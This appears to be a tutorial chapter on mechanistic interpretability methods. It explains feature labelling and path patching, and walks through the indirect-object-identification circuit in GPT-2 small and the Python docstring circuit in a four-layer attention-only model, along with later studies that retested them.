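Most neurons are harder to interpret than this. Elhage and colleagues had trouble forming hypotheses about them, except for some early neurons that respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. A later note on their paper cites evidence that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often study features instead. A feature is a direction in the activations, learned by an auxiliary network, that tends to respond to one recognisable property of the text. Researchers label features the same way they label neurons, by looking at the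 examples that activate them most strongly.

The strongest examples are a biased sample. A neuron that responds most to prices might respond moderately to all numbers, and the moderate responses could matter more for the task. A different collection of text could also suggest a different label. It helps to read examples from the whole range of activations, along with passages that fit the label but don't activate the neuron.

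Even an accurate label describes only what activates the neuron. To see what the neuron does, the researcher can project the vector it adds to the residual stream onto the unembedding vectors, as in DLA. In the last MLP layer, this captures the neuron's whole effect on the logits, apart from the final normalization. In earlier layers, the neuron may also affect the logits through later components, and the projection leaves out these indirect effects.

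### From an observation to a hypothesis that can fail

A hypothesis about what a component does should state where the component acts, what it reads, what it writes and which later part uses the output. A vaguer claim, such as "this head is involved with names", fits almost any experimental result. A good rule is to write the hypothesis down before the next experiment, along with a result that would prove it wrong.

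The "Alex Hart" tutorial applies this to a two-layer model. It first predicts that a previous-token head would have to write at the position of "Hart", and that the head's output should matter only when the first "Alex" changes. In the patching results, only head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2) fits. The tutorial then checks the head's attention pattern, which does show it attending to the previous token. Because the prediction came first, the pattern could have contradicted it. Patching also picked out head 1.1, but its pattern wasn't recognisable, and the tutorial leaves it unexplained, which is better than giving it a vague label.

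The full hypothesis is that head 0.2 writes at the position of "Hart" that the previous token was "Alex", and head 1.6 uses this in its keys to find "Hart" and copy it. To test this, a researcher could replace what head 0.2 contributes to those keys with its output from a prompt about Sarah Hart. Head 1.6 should then attend much less to "Hart", and if it doesn't, the hypothesis is wrong. Some attention might remain, because a second route, based on positions, may also lead head 1.6 to the name. The researcher should therefore decide beforehand how far the attention weight must fall to support the hypothesis.

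## Tracing the indirect-object circuit back from the output

The "Alex Hart" hypothesis covered two heads, while Wang and colleagues used the same approach to explain most of a task with 26 heads of GPT-2 small. They started at the model's answer and worked backwards. At each step, they used path patching to find the heads that feed into the part they already understood, then designed a test to check what each new group of heads does. Other researchers have since retested many of these steps, so we can see which conclusions held up.

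### The task and the reference prompts

A typical IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with "Mary" as the right answer. One simple algorithm is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because this algorithm is so obvious. They generated prompts from 15 templates, with the two names in either order and random single-token first names, places and objects.

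Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name's average probability was only 49% because other words can also follow "to".

Wang and colleagues used reference prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no right answer. They patched in activations from these prompts, and they ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over the same prompts. Every original prompt repeats a name, so an average over the original prompts would still contain the information that a name occurs twice. They averaged within each template to preserve the grammar at each position.

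The reference prompts also call for a name after "to", so the circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John but not why it predicts a name at all.

### Path patching step by step

Activation patching measures a head's total effect. If a head in layer 7 changes the answer, it may write towards "Mary" directly, or it may change where a head in layer 9 attends, and the total effect doesn't distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. The researcher picks one head as the sender and then picks a receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of some later heads.

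1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the reference prompt, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again, replacing the sender's output with its value from the reference prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLP layers and the normalization steps recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.
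5. Measure how much the logit difference has changed, and average over many pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

As an invented example, suppose head A adds 1 to the logit difference directly and also feeds head B's queries, and B adds 2 only when it gets A's signal. Activation patching on A lowers the difference by 3. Path patching from A to the output lowers it by 1, because step 2 holds B at its original output. Path patching from A to B's queries lowers it by 2.

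A "direct" route from the sender to the receiver can pass through MLP layers here, because those layers recompute in step 2. The method blocks only routes through other heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed the technique into a general way of stating and testing claims about where in a model a behaviour happens.

### Heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues first made the final residual stream the receiver and tried each head at the last token as the sender. Only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

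The three helpful heads attend strongly from the last token to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that these heads attend to the right name and copy whatever name they attend to. The attention pattern can't confirm the copying, which needed separate tests.

They first used 500 real prompts to test whether the heads copy names. They compared how much a head attended to each name with how far its output pointed towards that name's unembedding vector, and the correlation was above 0.81. Copying predicts a high correlation, but the test covers only the names a head attends to on this task.

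The copy score is a more general test. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, calculated what the head would write if it attended only there, and converted the result to logits:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_O W_V\, x_{\text{name}})\, W_U$$

The copy score is the share of samples in which the name is among the five highest logits. Over 1,000 samples, all three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. The calculation ignores where a head actually attends, so it tests whether the head copies a name separately from how it chooses one. Wang and colleagues called the three heads name movers.

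Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' outputs and repeated the calculation, they got a score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They called the two heads negative name movers.

### Heads that steer the name movers

If name movers copy whatever name they attend to, the next question is why they attend to "Mary" and not "John". The copying tests had already covered the heads' values. The key at "Mary" can't contain the information that John is the repeated name, because "Mary" comes before the second "John". Wang and colleagues therefore looked at the queries at the last token. Their argument for ruling out the keys was reasonable, but they didn't test it.

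Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out when the name movers' queries were the receiver. Patching all four at once moved some of the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". These heads normally keep attention away from the subject of the sentence, so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads.

The four S-inhibition heads appear to work jointly. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found that the smallest set of last-token heads sufficient for the behaviour in GPT-2 small was three of these four. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, against a sufficiency threshold of 0.9. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) found that attribution patching gave these heads low individual scores and removed some of them when pruning was aggressive. The paper's hybrid method kept all four by using attribution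 patching only for a lenient first round of pruning.

### Separating position from name

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways. They could write which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (the place where "John" first occurs). In an ordinary prompt both signals point to the same word, so Wang and colleagues made prompts that separate them:

- "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" keeps the position of the repeated name but replaces the name itself with an unrelated one.
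- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps John as the repeated name but inverts the position, because he now comes first.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both.

They combined these changes to get six datasets. They ran the model on the original prompts, replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from each dataset, and measured the logit difference. They used ordinary activation patching on all four heads together because path patching would have ignored the effects that later heads in the circuit have on one another.

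| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The name movers now attended to "John" and copied it, which is what the hypothesis predicts. A simple sum fits all six results well:

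$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference.

Wang and colleagues could not determine exactly what the position signal contains. When they patched in outputs from prompts with a longer opening, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal isn't the absolute position of the name. They expected it to be mainly the distance between the two mentions of John, but their test kept that distance constant, so it couldn't show whether distance mattered.

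Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer. They split the output of each attention layer into features, then removed the layer 5 features one at a time. For three features, removal clearly lowered the logit difference. All three seemed to respond to a repeated word that had earlier appeared just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal is whether the repeated name comes before or after "and" in "Mary and John".

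They then tested the idea without using the features. They patched the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", using prompts with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions. This changed the name, its absolute position and the distance between mentions, but not which side of the "and" it was on. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of replacing those outputs with zeros. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. These results rule out both distance and a general label such as "second name in the sentence" as the main signal. They leave open whether other joining words would work as "and" does.

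### Where the model detects the repeated name

The S-inhibition heads attend from the last token to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They pass on the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so earlier heads must have written that information at the second "John". Wang and colleagues therefore used the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver and tried each head at the second "John" as the sender.

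Four heads had a clear effect. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first "John" ("went"), as induction heads do. Tests on repeated random tokens supported both labels. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads with the strongest attention to the earlier copy of a token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after the earlier copy, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token.

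An induction head relies on an earlier head to mark "went" as the word that follows "John". Path patching with the induction heads' keys at "went" as the receiver found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the previous token. As with the "Alex Hart" prompt, the hypothesis predicted this result.

Wang and colleagues then checked that the induction and duplicate-token heads supply the position signal by patching in their outputs from prompts with an altered position signal. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. So the S-inhibition heads seem to get the position from these earlier heads and the name from somewhere else, perhaps directly from the second "John".

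Kissane and colleagues' work may also explain why head 5.1, another induction head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, does not appear in the circuit. On repeated random tokens, 5.1 attended weakly to the expected next token (less than 0.3) when only one token matched, and strongly (over 0.7) when a longer stretch matched. Head 5.5 already attended at 0.7 with one matching token. In the example prompt, the words before the two mentions of John differ, so only one token matches, which is enough for 5.5 to attend strongly but not for 5.1.

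### The full circuit and its untested parts

The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. GPT-5 can recite several of them from memory, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* found.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Point to the first "John" |
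| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Point to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Keep the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Last token | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

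On their own these heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference, although the circuit failed the hardest tests of whether it was complete.

The evidence is stronger for some labels than for others. Patching results, attention patterns and a test on the weights all support the name-mover label. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are in the table because they affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, but their attention patterns are less clear. Head 5.8 gives the word after the first "John" an attention weight of less than 0.1. Head 0.10 did not show up in the random-token test. On ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it also attends to the earlier mention.

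Wang and colleagues also list checks they had no time for. They did not examine the duplicate-token heads' weights to see whether these heads detect matching tokens and copy a position. They also did not work out how the induction heads produce a position signal or explain the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns.

This matters when both names occur twice. In prompts that Wang and colleagues wrote to confuse the model, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second mention of each name, which the circuit doesn't account for. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the name movers still attended mainly to the correct name in prompts that repeat both.

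The labels also describe what a head does on one task. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features most closely linked to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. Head 10.2, for example, is a backup name mover in the table, but it was also the most important head in layer 10 in two other experiments, one on copying digits and one on completing web addresses.

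### Why some heads lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues knew that the negative name movers read names and lower their logits, but not why a model would have such heads. They guessed that the heads hedge the prediction, which reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. The label "negative name mover" describes the heads' effect on this task, but not what they respond to in general.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open dataset similar to GPT-2's training text. They found that the head's main role is to suppress copying. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. On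 the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so 10.7 lowers its logit even though "Mary" is the right answer.

McDougall and colleagues tested both halves of this mechanism on the weights of head 10.7. They calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a given token, and for 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most. They then gave the head a query representing a prediction of one token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head attended more to that token than to any other.

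The head seems to respond to the model's predictions. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so a head that only matched tokens might have produced the same attention result. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the predicted token in the query with an ordinary input token, and the match was much weaker.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything it does apart from copy suppression. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the token it reads from, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the model's predictions with those after a full ablation of the head's direct effect:

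$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression left}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

$D$ is the average KL divergence from the normal model's predictions, and the result was 76.9%.

The 76.9% figure depends heavily on how they measured the effect. Measured by the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error), copy suppression explained 45%. The 76.9% version also left much of the head's own attention pattern in place. When they recalculated attention using only the predicted token, they recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after adding similar words and fitting two adjustments for each token. Parts of the same procedure also recovered more than half the effect for many other late heads, although head 10.7 scored highest. The evidence that the head suppresses copying is strong, but it is less certain how much of its behaviour this explains.

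Researchers still don't know why such heads form. Removing 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which fits Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging, but McDougall and colleagues point out that this could be a side effect. The explanation also may not apply to every negative head. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and found a negative head, 19.1, that may make "John" less likely instead, which would help the model answer correctly.

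### Backup heads

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any. They ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with those heads ablated, they found other heads writing "Mary" to the output. Even head 10.7 had switched to increasing the logit difference. They kept the eight strongest heads that did not already belong to another class and called them backup name movers. They describe their cutoff of a 2% effect as arbitrary.

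The eight heads share the result of one ablation experiment, but they behave differently in the undamaged model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 look like weaker name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 favours "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and makes that name a less likely output.

Copy suppression explains part of the recovery. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). A head's share of the repair is

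$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so there is less for these heads to suppress.

Backup heads raise the logit of a name they attend to, and they attend to it less while the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the backup heads respond to. When they removed the part of the name movers' output that points towards "Mary" before it reached the later heads' queries, most backup heads hardly changed.

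Wang and colleagues described the backup heads as taking over only after an ablation. Head 10.6 seems to fit that description. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that it attends to the right name with a weight of 0.29 in the undamaged model but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the researchers removed the name movers, it contributed 0.21.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. An ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a head that starts working after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore changed the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gradually, using pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. They set the strength of the name signal, $\lambda$, to values between 1 (normal) and −1 (the signal for the other name), with 0 favouring neither. For a later head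 $r$ they fitted

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $E_r$ is how much the head supports the right answer. A head that switches on would stay flat at first and then rise. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed a straight line instead, and each had a negative slope, so they supported the answer more as the name movers' signal weakened. On this account the heads already oppose the name movers in the normal model, and an ablation releases that opposition. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.886, followed by 11.2 at −0.127.

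This is good evidence against a sudden switch for those seven heads. However, Ahmad and colleagues checked the line at extra values that lay between the ones they had fitted, so another smooth curve might fit as well. When they left out the measurements from the normal model, two of the ten heads no longer passed their test, while one earlier head, which the name movers can't affect, started to pass. Head 10.6, the example from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, showed no reliable slope. The two studies may not contradict each other, because one removed the name movers and measured 10.6's direct contribution, while the other swapped their signal and measured its total effect. It is still unclear whether 10.6 is dormant before an ablation.

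It is also unclear why models compensate in this way. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so at least that part of the compensation doesn't require it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) suggests instead that the backup heads may be able to move names all along, and that removing the name movers may preserve a signal that the backup heads then act on.

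### The MLP layers

Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of the circuit and let them run normally in all the experiments above, because the task requires moving information between positions, which only attention heads can do. In separate tests, ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, while ablating any other single MLP layer had little effect. But ablating all the layers after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so "John" had the higher logit.

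The model therefore depends on something from the later MLP layers, and several of them can probably supply it. The layers might transform the signals passing between the heads, or keep the residual stream in a state that the heads can read. Wang and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

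## Tracing the docstring circuit by corrupting one input at a time

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, patched whole outputs, as in ordinary activation patching, and varied which part of the prompt they corrupted. Wang and colleagues had instead used path patching, with the same kind of reference prompt throughout, and varied the route they patched. Each corruption in the docstring study removes one piece of information, so a drop in performance shows where the model holds that piece. This method is simpler than path patching, but it doesn't test the connections between heads, which the researchers had to infer from where each head reads and writes.

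The model, attn-only-4l, has four layers of attention heads (layers 0 to 3) and no MLP layers. It was small enough to patch every head at every token position.

### Three ways to complete a docstring

A docstring is a description at the start of a Python function. One common style gives each of the function's arguments, or inputs, its own line. The example below adapts one from Conmy and colleagues:

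```
def prepare(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """Get the data ready for a run

    :param state: current condition
    :param size: number of items
    :param
```

The next word should be "shape", because "shape" follows "size" in the definition on the first line. Heimersheim and Janiak listed three algorithms that could produce this answer. The model could take the argument from the previous docstring line, find it in the definition, and output the argument after it. It could count lines and output the third argument on the third line. Or it could exclude the names the docstring has already used and prefer the earliest remaining one.

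All three algorithms gave the same answer on the researchers' first prompts. If the arguments are "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has covered "load" and "size", each algorithm outputs "files". The researchers therefore added more arguments to the definition.

| Algorithm | Answer for "load, size, files, last" | Answer for the longer example above |
|---|---|---|
| Match the preceding argument | files | shape |
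| Count lines (ignoring "self") | files | state |
| Exclude used names | files | files |

In the longer prompts, only matching gives the right answer. The model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%, still far above the 17% expected from guessing among six names. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model both matches and counts lines to some degree, although either should be enough for the original task. The longer prompts let them study matching without explaining the other algorithms, but made the task less natural.

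### Following each piece of information

The researchers used three kinds of corrupted prompt. In terms of the example, they replaced:

1. the answer, "shape", in the definition;
2. the earlier names, "state" and "size", in the definition;
3. the names "state" and "size" in the docstring.

For each kind of corruption, they first patched the residual stream from the corrupted run into the clean one, one layer and position at a time. This shows where the model needs the missing information at each layer. They then patched the output of each head at each position to find which heads had moved that information, and checked those heads' attention patterns in an ordinary run. Their metric was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the highest-scoring wrong name, which was chosen again after each patch. Without patching, this difference averaged about 0.5 over 50 prompts with randomly generated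 names.

The residual-stream results show information moving between positions. The "last param" in the table is the final token, where the model predicts the next name.

| Corrupted names | Before layer 0 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the definition | "shape" | "shape" | "shape" | Last "param" |
| Earlier names in the definition | "size" | Comma after "size" | "shape" | Last "param" |
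| Names in the docstring | "size" in the docstring | Last "param" | Last "param" | Last "param" |

The first row shows that the answer stays at its own position until layer 3, where something copies it to the last "param". Heads 3.0 and 3.6 had the largest effects there. From the last "param", both attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to "shape" as to the others. Heimersheim and Janiak called these heads argument movers. They are similar to the name movers in the IOI circuit, but the evidence here is weaker because the researchers reported no separate test of copying like Wang and colleagues' copy score.

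The second row shows how the model marks "shape" as the name that follows "size". Replacing "state" had only a small effect, so the model relies mostly on the name just before the answer. Information about "size" moves first to the comma and then to "shape", although some of it still matters at the position of "size" after layer 1. Two heads had effects that match these steps. Head 1.4 writes at the comma and attends to "size", and head 2.0 writes at "shape" and attends to the comma. Both heads also attend to tokens a little further back, and sometimes to the current token, so the researchers called them fuzzy previous-token heads.

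In the docstring, the model needs only "size", not "state". Layer 1 moves this information straight to the last "param", again through head 1.4. The head attends from the last "param" to "size", the word that followed the previous "param". This is how an induction head attends, but "size" would be the wrong answer here.

Heimersheim and Janiak combine the three results into one explanation. By layer 3, the last "param" holds "size", and the position of "shape" holds the information that "size" came before it. The argument movers use the information at "param" in their queries and the information at "shape" in their keys, so they attend to "shape" and copy it. Patching the movers' outputs showed that they depend on all three pieces of information, but not how that information reaches them. Path patching could check this, for example by replacing only what head 1.4 contributes to the movers'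 queries.

### A head with two jobs

Head 1.4 might still have been doing the same thing in both places. To test this, Heimersheim and Janiak made short prompts consisting of a start marker, a chosen token, three different words, and the chosen token again. From the last token, an induction head should attend to the first of the three words, and a previous-token head should attend to the third.

Head 1.4's attention depended on the chosen token. With "param", it attended like an induction head. With a comma, it attended mainly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the start marker, which probably means it was inactive.

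Head 1.4's behaviour also depends on tokens other than the last one. When the researchers replaced the third word with an equals sign, the head behaved like an induction head even at a comma. They think this helps with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, where the token just before the comma is a value rather than an argument name. They don't know how the head switches between behaviours.

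In a follow-up, researchers sorted about 5 million rows of head 1.4's attention patterns on training data and found other behaviours, such as attending from one indented line to a more deeply indented one. When they made the head attend only to the start marker at the relevant position, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 25% on an induction task and from 100% to 4% on an indentation task.

### How the model finds the latest docstring line

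In the docstring, "state" and "size" both follow "param", so an ordinary induction head should attend to them equally. Head 1.4 attends much more to "size", the more recent one, and Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to know how it distinguishes the two.

Head 1.4's attention hardly changed when the researchers swapped the positional embeddings of the two words, even though these embeddings, which tell the model each token's position, were the obvious explanation. The results were similar when they swapped the embeddings of whole lines, and when they allowed for positional information that the layer 0 heads might have passed on.

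The model has another source of position, the causal mask, which is the rule that a head can't read ahead. A head at a later position has more tokens to divide its attention among. Suppose a head gives the start marker a score of $b$ and every other token a lower score of $s$. After $n$ ordinary tokens, its weight on the marker is

$$A_n = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + n e^{s}}$$

which falls as $n$ grows. As an invented example, let the marker count as much as 20 ordinary tokens. If "state" is token 30 and "size" is token 40, the weights are $20/50 = 0.40$ and $20/60 \approx 0.33$. The head therefore writes less of the marker's information at "size", and a later head could use the difference to find the more recent word.

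Head 0.4 has roughly this kind of attention pattern. To find out whether head 1.4 uses it, the researchers compared four runs.

| What they swapped between "state" and "size" | Which word head 1.4 prefers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "size" |
| Positional embeddings | Still "size" |
| Head 0.4's attention patterns | "state" |
| Both | "state" |

This is good evidence that head 0.4 supplies the positional information. The swap changes only one head's attention and keeps the words and their order the same, and the obvious alternative failed the same test. But the test measured head 1.4's attention, so it doesn't show how much the model's final answer depends on this mechanism.

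### What the corruptions couldn't show

Head 0.4 didn't appear in any of the patching results because its output was nearly the same in both runs. The corrupted prompts contained different names but had the same layout.

The researchers missed head 0.2 for a similar reason, since none of the corruptions changed "param". They looked for an earlier head because head 1.4 can work as an induction head only if one records at "size" that the previous token was "param". They ran an extra experiment that replaced the earlier "param" and examined the attention patterns in layer 0. Head 0.2 mattered and had the right pattern, but they were less confident about its role than about the roles of the other heads.

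At one point, the researchers replaced "param" with "arg", assuming the two words were interchangeable. The results confused them until they realised that the model treats "param" differently, as it does "self". A corrupted prompt can therefore remove more information than intended, as well as less.

Conmy and colleagues left heads 0.2 and 0.4 out of their reference circuit because they aren't relevant when only the names vary. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, included both in their list of correct heads. A discovery method that misses these heads could therefore get a different score depending on which list is used. Hsu and colleagues' own method found a circuit with neither head, which isn't surprising, since they also varied only the names.

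Connections can disappear in the same way. AutoCircuit's *Docstring official*, which defines the circuit in code for later experiments, includes a connection from the token embeddings to head 2.0's keys but assigns it no positions. A comment in the code suggests this is because the comma never varies. Head 2.0 still has to find that comma, but we can't tell how from these prompts.

### How much the circuit explains

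Besides the six heads above, the circuit includes two supporting heads. Head 0.5 can change the logit difference by up to 1.1, and it appeared in most of the patching results. It attends like a duplicate-token head, but when the researchers made every position attend only to itself, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. The head mostly converts each token into a form that later heads can use.

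Head 1.2 is also a duplicate-token head. It seems to reduce the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring, which makes the model less likely to repeat "size". Corrupting the head's output at the docstring names lowered the logit difference by only 0.12.

As a final check, Heimersheim and Janiak kept these eight heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with values from corrupted prompts.

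| Heads left working | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Eight-head circuit | 42% |
| Circuit plus 1.0 | 48% |
| Circuit plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |
| Chance | 17% |

The eleven-head circuit is an incomplete explanation, even though its 58% accuracy slightly exceeds the full model's. It leaves out heads 0.0 and 2.2, which together lower the full model's accuracy. A fairer comparison is with the model without those two heads, which reaches 72%. By that measure, the original circuit recovers 45% of the improvement over chance, and the eleven-head circuit recovers 75%.

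The three extra heads also add more to the circuit's accuracy than to the explanation of how it works. Head 1.0 looks like another fuzzy previous-token head, and head 2.3 attends about equally to all the names in the definition. Both seem to matter only when most other heads are ablated. The researchers couldn't explain what head 0.1 does.

The check doesn't test heads 0.2 and 0.4 either. Their outputs hardly differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the circuit should score about 42% with or without them.

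Hsu and colleagues repeated the measurement using only prompts that the full model gets right, and replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages. The eight-head circuit answered 54% of these prompts correctly and the eleven-head circuit 66%. Their own method found a different set of heads that scored 57% without head 2.0, which carries information to "shape" in Heimersheim and Janiak's account. A set of heads can therefore reach a similar accuracy without one of the steps in the explanation, so accuracy alone is weak evidence for what each head does. Head 2.0 may still be important in the intact model.

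The connections are less certain than the heads. Heimersheim and Janiak had no software for patching individual connections, so they left this test to others. Conmy and colleagues later ran it and got the average logit difference of −1.6 reported earlier. When they kept all the connections between the eight heads, the figure rose to −0.62. The heads therefore use some connections that the explanation leaves out. ACDC also included head 1.0 in its circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added to theirs only because it improved accuracy.

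Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) got similarly mixed results from the statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They found no unnecessary connections in the docstring circuit, but the circuit and the full model did not perform equally well on the task, and the rest of the model still held relevant information after they removed the circuit. Average results can also hide large failures. Among a million sampled pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found docstring cases where the circuit's divergence from the model was more than five standard deviations above the mean.

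Because Heimersheim and Janiak patched one head at a time, they may also have missed heads that cover for each other. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used further training to concentrate behaviours, including docstring completion, in fewer connections. Cutting the whole docstring circuit reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, but removing any single connection from the largest docstring circuit lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. That model had been trained to concentrate behaviours, so the result may not apply to attn-only-4l.

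Heimersheim and Janiak didn't explain how the model counts lines or why head 2.2 makes the answers worse. All their corrupted prompts were still docstrings, so the experiments don't show why the model predicts an argument name at all. They also don't show why the argument movers copy the name that follows "size" in the definition but not the words that follow it in the docstring.

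## Testing a proposed explanation

A circuit of eleven heads from the docstring model got slightly more answers right than the full model did, although nobody could say what one of those heads does. A good score for the whole circuit therefore doesn't show that the label on each head is right, so researchers have to test both the circuit and the labels. No test proves an explanation, but in practice an explanation is finished when it has passed tests that the most plausible alternatives would have failed and the researcher can say how much of the behaviour it leaves out.

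### Two possible jobs for the same heads

A test can support a hypothesis only if some rival hypothesis predicts a different result. For example, the duplicate-token and induction heads in the IOI circuit act at the second "John", and they could be sending later heads either the identity of the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. The table compares Wang and colleagues' patching results with what each possibility predicts, using the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads as the reference.

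| Source of the patched outputs | Prediction if the heads write the name | Prediction if they write the position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated names | Clear drop | Clear drop | Clear drop |
| Different names, same positions | Clear drop | Little change | Less than 8% of the S-inhibition drop |
| Altered position signal | Little change | Clear drop | At least 88% of the S-inhibition drop |

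The researchers found these heads using prompts with three unrelated names. Those prompts can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because they remove the name and the position together. The other two patches can, and their results favour position. If neither patch had made a difference, both hypotheses would have been wrong, and the heads might only have been signalling that some name was repeated.

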